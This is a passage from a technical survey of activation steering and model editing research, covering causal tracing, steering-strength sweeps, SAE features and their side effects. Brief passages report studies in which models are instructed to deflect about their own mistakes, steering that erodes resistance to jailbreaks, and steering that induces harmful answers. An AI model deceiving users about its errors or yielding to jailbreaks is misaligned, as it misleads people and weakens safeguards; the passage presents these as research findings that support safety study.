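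In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer did not mean that editing that layer worked better. They compared tracing results with editing success across 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

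ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggested that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

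Causal tracing is itself an intervention, so this is not a simple case of mistaking correlation for causation. Restoring activations shows where information about a fact passes through the network, but not necessarily where an edit can best replace that fact with a new one. A causal effect measured with one intervention may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of another.

Later work supports the doubts about tracing but suggests that where a model is edited can still matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. They had more success editing the layers that look up a fact and add it to the model's representation of the subject. Those edits held up better when they asked about the fact in a multiple-choice format, and the old facts were harder to bring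 back by retraining. For facts about athletes, they found those layers by looking for a sharp rise in probe accuracy, so probes helped them decide where to intervene.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behavior is located. They used probes for truthfulness to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. With an ordinary steering method, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. When they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, but none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

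*LACUNA* (2026) points out that such studies lack an independent record of which weights hold a fact, so they can't directly check whether a method has found the right weights. The link between location and control may also depend on how the model is built. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied a model with a separate, addressable memory and found that a single memory site controlled each measured fact. Interventions at the wrong site left recall intact.

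### When the proxy is a cause

Some directions do control behavior. For example, researchers can make a model decline requests by adding a refusal direction to its activations. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that such directions can be far from the ones that detect the problem. In its study of hallucination, one direction separated fake items from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, while the refusal direction, used as a detector, scored about 0.7. In four models, the cosine between the two directions was between 0.12 and 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Rotating the direction used for steering raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60%, which partly closed the gap between detection and control. For output format, a single vector worked for both.

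The objection therefore defeats any claim that internal directions are mere by-products. A more serious problem for the correlation explanation is that proxies that do cause the behavior also stop tracking it. Raising a pure by-product would not change behavior at any strength. But in Liu and colleagues' steering experiment, accuracy rose and then fell as steering strength increased, so their intervention caused changes in the answers and still stopped helping.

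The truth-probe experiment produced a similar curve. As Tiwari and colleagues deleted more of the features that mattered to both the probe and the model, the share of flipped answers rose to a peak at about 96 features and then declined. The model kept giving clear true-or-false answers throughout. The lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way, so deleting them partly canceled the effect of deleting the first ones.

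A direction's effect can also change from one context to another. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting a concept separately in each context. In most of their models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. The same steering vector can therefore promote a concept in one sentence and suppress it in another. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well, but adding it made the concept less likely. Adding a by-product would have had no effect, so these directions must be causes, but with the opposite sign to what their detection scores suggested.

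Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, intervened on SAE features, probes and other interpretable quantities in four models. Many interventions made the models write about a chosen topic, but they often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

A proxy that is partly a cause of the behavior and partly a by-product could produce the whole curve. Because the cosine between the detection and control directions is between 0.12 and 0.20, activations have to move about five to eight units along the detection direction to move one unit along the control direction, and nearly all of that movement is perpendicular to the control direction. The movement along the control direction could account for the early gains. The rest might be harmless in small amounts, but a large enough push takes the activations far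 from anything the network normally produces.

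## The range explanation: a cause that works only near its usual values

According to the range explanation, the proxy causes the behavior, but only near the values it normally takes. Steering can push the activations well past those values, where the link may weaken or reverse. This would explain the rise and fall in accuracy that Liu and colleagues found.

A real cause can stop working at high strength in two ways. Token probabilities must sum to one, so a push that favors one token may favor another even more. A large push can also produce activations that the rest of the network doesn't process normally.

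### A simplified model of steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied competition between tokens in a model simple enough to solve exactly, with no attention and no stack of layers. For each context (the text so far), the model stores a list of numbers h and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

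The vocabulary of the training data is divided into concepts that share no tokens, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after any context from its own concept and a lower one after any other context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly.

The steering vector v is the usual difference of averages, here between contexts that show the target concept and contrasting ones that don't. Adding αv to h changes the logit of each token z by αL(z), apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax. L(z), called the token's log-odds in the paper, is the average log-probability of z after the concept's contexts minus its average after the contrasting ones. A value of 1 means the token is typically about 2.7 times as likely after the concept's contexts.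 In this setup, every token of the target concept has positive log-odds, and every other token has log-odds of zero or below.

### Why a token's probability rises and then falls

If p(z) is the probability of token z before steering, its probability at strength α is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αL(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αL(z′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Differentiating with respect to α gives

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · [L(z) − L̄(α)],

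where L̄(α) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token therefore gains probability only while its log-odds are above the current average. But steering moves probability toward tokens with high log-odds, which raises the average. The average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the log-odds, so it keeps rising as long as tokens with different log-odds remain in play.

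Suppose a model is being steered toward joy and can continue "I feel" with "happy", "ecstatic" or "tired". These words have initial probabilities of 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69, and log-odds of 1, 2 and 0.

| Steering strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "happy" | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| "ecstatic" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| "tired" | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
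| Both joy words | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Average log-odds | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.62 |

As steering toward joy gets stronger, "happy" at first becomes more likely and "tired" less likely. The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.1, when the average log-odds reach 1, and then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. Steering favors "happy" over "tired" at every strength, so the cause never stops working. "Happy" becomes less likely only because steering favors "ecstatic" even more.

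Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that almost every token follows this pattern, with a single peak. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, which always rise, and those with the lowest, which always fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak before any token inside it, but some may gain probability at first. For example, when researchers steer from uppercase toward lowercase letters, Greek letters have log-odds of zero. After an uppercase context, the average log-odds value starts below zero, so Greek letters become more likely until the average passes zero.

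The peak's position also depends on the context. If "ecstatic" had started at 0.001 instead of 0.01, with "tired" making up the difference, "happy" would have peaked at a strength of 3.3. A fixed strength can therefore be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

### Why the concept can keep rising

The total probability of the target concept, F, behaves differently from the probability of a single word. It follows

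dF/dα = F(1 − F) · (average log-odds inside the concept − average log-odds outside it).

The difference in parentheses is always positive here, because every token in the concept has higher log-odds than every token outside it. F therefore always rises, slowly when it is close to 0 or 1 and faster in between, which gives an S-shaped curve. In the example, the total for the two joy words climbs from 0.31 to 0.99 while "happy" rises and then falls.

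Concepts that contain neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds lose probability at both extremes of steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability of these concepts returns to its unsteered value, but under the formula in their theorem it goes to zero.

In the example, a count of joyful words levels off, while a measure that requires the word "happy" rises and then falls. A test question with one right answer is more like the second measure. Raising a model's confidence could first raise the probability of the right answer and then raise that of a wrong one more, although Liu and colleagues didn't check whether this caused the decline they found.

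The concept's steady rise also depends on which token has the highest log-odds. If a dash replaced "ecstatic" and had the same numbers, "happy" would be the only joy word, and the concept would rise and fall as "happy" does.

### The cost to ordinary prediction

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6.

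For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that steering raises cross-entropy by approximately

½ α² × (variance of the log-odds, averaged over contexts).

In the example, steering at strength α raises cross-entropy by about 0.12α². At a strength of 0.1, the joy words gain 2.3 percentage points of probability and cross-entropy rises by 0.0012. At 0.2, the gain roughly doubles to 4.6 points, but the rise in cross-entropy roughly quadruples to 0.0049. Weak steering can therefore seem to do almost no harm, even though the harm grows faster than the benefit.

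There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and small changes near a minimum barely affect it. Real models haven't reached the minimum for every task, so a small push in a good direction could improve their performance. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the early accuracy gains that Liu and colleagues measured.

### Very strong steering drowns out the prompt

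In the simplified model, cross-entropy would keep growing roughly in proportion to α at high strengths. A real transformer behaves differently because it rescales its activations to a standard size before each block and before the output. Later blocks read only the rescaled activations, so the amount they add stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The final logits approach

LN(v)Wᵀ,

where LN is the rescaling and W is the matrix that turns activations into logits. The prompt doesn't appear in this expression. With enough steering, the model has the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote, and cross-entropy levels off at a high value.

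This can happen at fairly modest strengths. Suppose v is as long as the original activation and perpendicular to it. At α = 10, the sum has a cosine of 0.995 with v, so it points almost entirely in the steering direction. Later blocks can still respond to what remains of the prompt, but it is a small part of their input.

### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and math. For each concept, they built the vector from 500 texts that showed it and 500 that did not.

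The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted in models of every size. At very high strength, steering toward joy favored words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic", and steering toward evil favored "terror" and "murderous". But the plots show only the tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200, so they can't confirm that nearly all tokens follow the pattern. The log-odds correctly identified the tokens that would eventually dominate when the researchers steered the last layer, but other tokens generally dominated when they steered intermediate layers.

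The results were cleanest for cross-entropy. On a million tokens of web text, it rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at high strengths. Steering toward evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The prediction of an S-shaped curve for whole concepts held less reliably, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as "more often true than false". The curves were more erratic when the researchers steered early layers, less consistent for Llama 2, and messier for hard concepts such as lying than for easy ones such as joy. In some cases a dash or a period became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output broke down.

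Some of the irregularities came from the measurement. A judge model classified 32 completions for each of 12 prompts by whether they expressed the concept. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early peak that stricter instructions mostly removed. Under the original instructions, the judge also accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high concept score didn't mean the output was usable. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), by contrast, trait scores peaked at moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout.

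The theorems rest on strong assumptions. No real model is perfectly trained, real concepts overlap, and an ordinary prompt contains several concepts at once. An abstract trait such as honesty also has no fixed list of words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed only steering vectors made from a difference of averages and left other methods, such as SAE steering, for future work.

The rise and fall of single tokens' probabilities follows whenever steering adds a fixed multiple of α to each logit, even if training was imperfect. The steady rise of the concept's probability also requires tokens inside the concept to have higher average log-odds than those outside it. Neither result covers changes that steering causes in the layers between the intervention and the output.

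### What happens between the intervention and the output

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed that activations from ordinary text lie near a particular surface, and that later layers handle activations less reliably the farther they are from that surface. They tested two models with pairs of answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They defined preference as the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They based their measure of utility, the ability to give a sensible answer, on the pair's total probability.

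As steering strength increased, preference first rose almost in a straight line and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues describe the two curves as

preference = (aα + b) · D(α) + c
utility = d · D(α) + e,

where D(α) lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how well the later layers can still read the activation. Steering moves preference directly through aα, but it affects utility only by reducing D. They found the same shapes when they scaled up changes to the model's weights instead of its activations.

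The formulas fit well, usually accounting for over 95% of the variation in the measurements. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers when it covers both positive and negative steering, so it could fit many smooth curves. The researchers also estimated D from the curves instead of measuring how far the activations had moved from the surface.

The flattening shows that the simplified softmax model is incomplete. In that model, the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes by α[L(z) − L(z′)], which is linear in α and so never flattens. But rescaling alone could explain the flattening, because it makes the logits settle at fixed values. The curves are therefore compatible with a surface of natural activations but don't require one.

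### Steering along a curve

If natural activations lie on a curved surface, pushing one in a straight line will take it off the surface, even if it starts and ends there. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 22% of the radius from the center, and at least 80% of the radius from every day. A path along the circle would instead pass through Wednesday and Thursday.

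Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues found such a loop in Llama 3.1 8B (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line.

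Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that were not neighbors along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any day. The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without intervention. The cumulative distance for weekdays was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, straight paths were about 2.8 times worse on average.

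They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output change in the natural order. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did, though the match was weaker for ages than for the other three tasks.

This is good evidence that steering in a straight line can pass through activations the model handles badly. But the experiments moved between two known answers. Someone who amplifies a proxy usually pushes past the last known example, where there may be no curve to follow. Days and ages have an obvious order, which traits such as honesty lack. And the measure of success was how closely the outputs resembled the model's usual outputs, which might be wrong.

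In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried curved steering on traits such as power-seeking and humor. Their method translates activations into curved coordinates, moves in a straight line there and translates the result back. On artificial data with little curvature, it performed about as well as ordinary steering. When curvature was high, ordinary steering moved points far from the surface the data lay on, while the curved method kept them much closer.

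The results on two small language models were mixed. Curved steering produced a larger change than straight steering in 10 of 16 comparisons, a smaller one in 5 and the same change in 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering for power-seeking raised the probability of choosing the matching answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. For rudeness in the same model, it raised the judge's score by 26 points, compared with 86 for straight steering. These comparisons measured how strongly the trait appeared, so they don't establish whether curved steering keeps the output coherent at strengths where straight steering fails.

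Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature in the language models directly. They trained another network to compress the activations, then divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. Many ratios were well above 1, which they took as evidence of curvature. But as defined in the paper, the ratio compares lengths in two different coordinate systems, so a flat surface would give a ratio of 2 if the network doubled every distance when it decompressed the points.

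Keeping activations natural in one respect can also make them less natural in another. Some methods rotate an activation toward a concept without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this approach on seven models. Probes could read the concepts from an activation's direction almost as well as from the full activation, but not from its length alone. Although this result seemed to support rotation, strong rotation often made the models much worse at predicting text.

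If an activation starts out perpendicular to the concept's direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction without changing its length shrinks the rest of its content to 71% of its original size. Adding a vector can produce the same cosine and leave the rest intact, but it makes the activation 40% longer. In the experiments, making strongly rotated activations 20% longer reduced perplexity (e raised to the power of the cross-entropy) by a factor of about 1.8 and had little effect on how strongly the concept appeared. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length leaves more room for the rest of the information.

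### Why moderate pushes often work

Weak steering can work, so not every departure from natural activations does serious damage. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers correct many small changes. They took an activation from ordinary text, rotated it by various angles without changing its length, and passed the results through several layers. Small rotations near the original activation changed the output less than equally small rotations farther away. The layers tended to pull nearby activations together, and the researchers call a region where this happens a basin.

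Two natural activations usually had a barrier between them, a zone where the layers pushed points apart. Artificial activations with similar overall statistics tended to share one basin, with no barrier. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.938 in every model tested.

On this account, steering works when it moves an activation into a different basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell in one basin and those from compliant answers in another. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. A push that leaves the activation in its original basin may have little effect because later layers undo it. If each prompt switches at a different steering strength, the average effect over many prompts could still rise smoothly.

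Finlayson and colleagues used this idea to choose a separate strength for each case when steering from English to Chinese. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did. The softmax model also predicts that the best strength varies with the context, but for a different reason, so the improvement doesn't favor either account.

An unnatural activation can also produce the intended behavior for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but it can activate pathways that are normally dormant. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a successful intervention may therefore work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Even if a strong intervention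 improves behavior, the proxy may not cause that behavior in ordinary use.

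## Measured limits of amplifying neurons, features and steering vectors

Researchers first ran into the problem of unnatural inputs in image networks. In 2009, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximization, a search for the image that most excites one neuron. The search usually starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the neuron's activation, a(x). The activation can climb far above anything a photograph produces, but the image tends to fill with fine patterns that look meaningless to people. Later methods therefore maximize

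a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described other constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step so that fragile patterns can't build up.

Images optimized to excite a unit can mislead even when the optimization is constrained. Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two photographs would excite a unit more. People were right 82% of the time after seeing optimized images for that unit, and 92% after seeing photographs that excited it strongly. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks whose optimized images showed whatever the researchers chose, although the units still responded normally to photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process optimized images differently from natural ones.

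The experiments below raise an activation directly, rather than by changing the input as activation maximization does, and then measure the model's behavior.

### Multiplying neurons

In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, does better on a task when its task-related neurons contribute more. For each of 12 tasks, they looked for neurons that were more active on task examples than on neutral text, then multiplied the outputs of 3 to 25 of them in one layer by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4. They tried 2,016 settings per task and measured the probability of the correct next token.

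In the five tasks where that probability started below 0.07, it rose by 27.85% on average and by 70.3% at most. In the seven where it started above 0.10, it rarely rose by more than 7%. Akhtar and colleagues attribute these smaller increases to saturation, meaning the relevant neurons already contribute as much as they usefully can.

These gains are percentages of the starting probability, which makes gains on hard tasks look large. The highest starting probability among the math tasks was 0.026, so a 28% gain adds at most 0.7 percentage points. The coding tasks gained 3.2% on average, but they started at 0.32 or higher, so that adds at least 1 point. The apparent ceiling may therefore come partly from dividing by a larger starting probability. The researchers also stopped the sweep where they expected larger multipliers to destabilize the model, so they had little chance of seeing a reversal.

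They used much larger multipliers, up to about 12, when GPT-2 Medium classified movie-review sentences as positive or negative. On the 66 sentences where the model was least sure, accuracy was flat at first, then climbed steeply and leveled off. The largest gain was 59.1 percentage points. Accuracy had started at 34.8%, worse than guessing, so reversing every answer would have gained about 30 points. On the 45 sentences where the model was most sure, accuracy didn't change at any setting.

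Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered the model's poetry fluency by 8 to 12 points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic, probably because the arithmetic neurons in layer 8 had already produced their output.

### Turning up SAE features

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one SAE feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, held at a high value. The model constantly brought up the bridge and sometimes claimed to be it. Anthropic researchers then studied features related to social bias in the same model. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results: steering had unpredictable side effects, extreme strengths made the output less coherent, and some features worked much better than others.

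An attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested a range of steering strengths. It added an Eiffel Tower feature to the activations in layer 15, and a judge model gave the answers separate ratings from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently. Weak steering had no visible effect. The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation in that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest value on ordinary text. At that strength, the average ratings were about 0.75 for the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. At higher strengths all three ratings fell, and the model produced strings such as "E E E E E".

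No single strength worked for every prompt. With the prompt "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. With a prompt asking for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly refer to the tower.

The experiment then ran the best setting on 400 instructions and compared it with prompting the model to mention the tower. Each answer's score was the harmonic mean of its three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The scores averaged 0.44 with steering and 1.67 with prompting. The steered model's average ratings were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, whose harmonic mean is 1.0. The much lower average score of 0.44 suggests that many answers scored zero on at least one rating, even though the average ratings look acceptable.

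Sprejer and colleagues compared prompting to Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that chooses SAE features and their values from a plain-language request. They asked two Llama models to answer 171 MMLU questions while showing one of 14 behaviors, such as humor or empathy. A judge model scored behavior and coherence out of 5.

| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
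|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell most for behaviors that exam questions don't normally elicit. When the 8B model was steered to be "educational", its accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the level of random guessing. Some of these errors were answers that counted as wrong because they were in the wrong format.

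Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. But prompting barely changed the 70B model's behavior, so it is unsurprising that it did no harm. They also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. The Eiffel Tower experiment showed that only a narrow range of strengths was useful, so a weaker setting might have kept some of the behavior with less harm.

The same default strength can also have different effects in different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied the same range of coefficients in several layers, scaling each coefficient by the typical size of the layer's activations. In a 2-billion-parameter model, that size was about 75 in layer 22 and 188 in layer 24, so each coefficient pushed about 2.5 times harder in layer 24, where coherence collapsed. In layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed coefficients above the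 range.

### Adding steering vectors

The reasoning experiment by Liu and colleagues shows most clearly that the target behavior itself can fall. The best strength for one dataset also doesn't transfer well to others. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it was 0.2 on CommonsenseQA, 0.3 on GSM8K and only 0.03 on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. For Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, it was 0.5 on GSM8K and 0.9 on CommonsenseQA.

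How well the confidence score predicted right answers was also a poor guide to where raising it would help. On GSM8K, the score at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.749, and steering added 2.1 points of accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the AUROC was 0.523, barely above chance, yet steering added 4.8 points. That gain was only 11 of 229 questions, so it may have been luck. The evidence of a gain is stronger for CommonsenseQA, where steering raised average accuracy from 50.4% to 53.6% over five runs with random sampling.

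*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports a much broader sweep, which steered layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviors included personality traits, deception, writing styles and impressions of famous people. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. For most behaviors, this score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. For a minority, mostly formatting habits, it kept rising with strength. Coherence and relevance to the question fell as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths.

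Bas and Novak then compared steering with prompting the same model. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 out of 100 versus 87.9) but much lower for public figures (51.4 versus 89.1). They suggest that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply facts about a person. The sweep only partly supports this. Public figures did worst there too, but personality traits peaked lower than character types such as pirates, even though they scored far higher than character types in the comparison with prompting. Which traits seem easy to steer evidently depends on how the test is run.

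Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried to restore honesty and compassion in models whose system prompts discouraged both traits. In the honesty test, the system prompt described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told the model to deflect questions about it. They scaled the steering vector so that a strength of 1 equals the average gap between honest and dishonest activations. They then looked for the setting that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence.

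For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best fixed strength for honesty was 4, or four times the normal gap. It raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, compared with 93 for a model told to be honest. For compassion, a strength of 2 raised the score from 25 to 78, close to the 81 that a compassionate system prompt produced. Coherence stayed at 87 or above in both cases. But accuracy on MMLU, normally 82.2%, dropped by about 13 points with honesty steering and 7 with compassion steering, a loss that the trait and coherence scores didn't reveal. At higher strengths, compassion steering pushed MMLU accuracy below 25%.

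A loss of ability can even be mistaken for successful steering. Herbster and colleagues also applied their honesty vector to impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to the other players. They used two methods that adjust the steering for each token. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one method and to 80% with the other. The method that produced 95% had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may also have played worse, although the researchers credit honesty and say that neither method measurably reduced ability. The 80% result is better evidence for honesty, because that method lowered the score by only about 3 points.

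### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Some side effects of steering don't show up in tests of general ability. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods and chose each strength from five values between 0.5 and 4 to maximize the gap between compliance with harmless requests and with harmful ones.

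With Llama 3.1 8B, the method that helped most raised compliance with these harmless requests from 84% to 94%. MMLU accuracy didn't change, but the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.87. On harmful requests that Goyal and Daumé disguised with known jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), the score fell from 0.55 to 0.25. Safety under jailbreaks fell for every combination of model and method, even though the researchers had included examples of proper refusals when building the vectors.

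They offer a plausible reason. In one layer of a Qwen model, the activations for disguised harmful requests were close to those for harmless ones, so a push toward compliance would affect both. They reported results only for the strengths they chose, so it is unclear whether a weaker push would have kept the benefit without the added risk.

### What gives way first

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven question modes. As steering strength rose, the match with the intended mode improved with no reversal, while fluency and correct formatting declined. The table compares this result with the other sweeps.

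| What was pushed | Target behavior at high strength | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Task neurons (Akhtar and colleagues) | Leveled off | Arithmetic neurons reduced poetry fluency |
| Eiffel Tower feature | Fell | Fluency and instruction-following fell before the peak |
| Question-mode features | Kept rising | Fluency and formatting fell |
| Confidence score (Liu and colleagues) | Fell | No separate fluency score |
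| Trait vectors (Bas and Novak) | Fell for most traits | Coherence and relevance fell from the start |

In the Eiffel Tower and trait experiments, the target behavior fell after the writing had already deteriorated. A model that can only repeat one letter can't mention the tower or sound agreeable, so the fall may be a symptom of general breakdown. It doesn't show that the feature or vector had started to suppress the behavior. The same may be true of the reasoning experiment, since disrupted reasoning would also produce wrong answers.

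The range explanation covers both possibilities, and these sweeps rarely distinguish between them. Distinguishing them would require checking whether the target behavior also becomes less common among answers that are still coherent.

### How scoring moves the peak

The steering strength at which scores start to fall can depend on the scoring rule, even when the answers are the same. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, an unsteered answer typically scores 0 for the tower and about 2 on each of the other ratings, for a simple average of 1.3. At the best steering strength, the average is about 1.1, so by this measure any steering makes the model worse. The harmonic mean gives the unsteered answer a 0, so it peaks instead at half the typical activation length.

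Counting only coherent answers can by itself make the number of harmful answers peak at an intermediate steering strength. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B and counted how many of 313 answers were both harmful and coherent. At a strength of 1, all 313 were coherent, but only one counted as harmful. Only 63 answers were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5, so the count at strength 5 could not exceed 4, however harmful the model's tendencies had become. A low count can mean that steering was too weak to have an effect or so strong that it destroyed the output.

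Bas and Novak warn that their judge may score exaggerated answers more highly, which would push the apparent peak toward higher strengths. They also left out answers that the judge refused to score or couldn't score clearly. If most of those were garbled, the averages at high strengths would look better than they should.

Herbster and colleagues checked their scores by having the same judge choose between pairs of answers, and the ranking of steering strengths stayed much the same. This check can't reveal a bias in the judge that affects both methods. They also measured how closely steered answers resembled those of a model with a normal system prompt, a measure that doesn't depend on the judge. That measure supported their choice of layer more directly than their choice of strength.

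### Limiting the push

The simplest way to avoid the downturn is to keep the steering strength below the point where it begins. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength at which the model still works normally, then choosing the strength below it that best expresses the concept without exceeding a fixed loss of quality. Other rules change the strength as the model writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes steering only the first few tokens, reducing the strength over time, and increasing it when a probe's score is low. Another rule is to try strong steering at each token, but use only weak steering if the model's predictions hardly change.

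Herbster and colleagues developed the two methods they used in Among Us, which push only the tokens that seem to need it. Let ρ be an activation's position along the steering direction v̂, and let m be the boundary that a probe draws between honest and dishonest activations. Both methods leave the activation alone if ρ is at or above m. Below m, the target method moves it to a chosen position s:

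h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂.

The mirror method reflects it across the boundary, with α controlling how far it goes:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂.

Suppose m = 0, s = 3 and α = 1. The target method moves activations at −1 and −4 both to 3, while the mirror method moves them to 1 and 4. Both methods leave an activation at 2 unchanged, whereas a fixed push would move all three by the same amount.

On Llama, these methods did not clearly improve the trade-off. The table gives the trait score and the loss in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, at each method's chosen setting.

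| Method | Honesty score | MMLU loss | Compassion score | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
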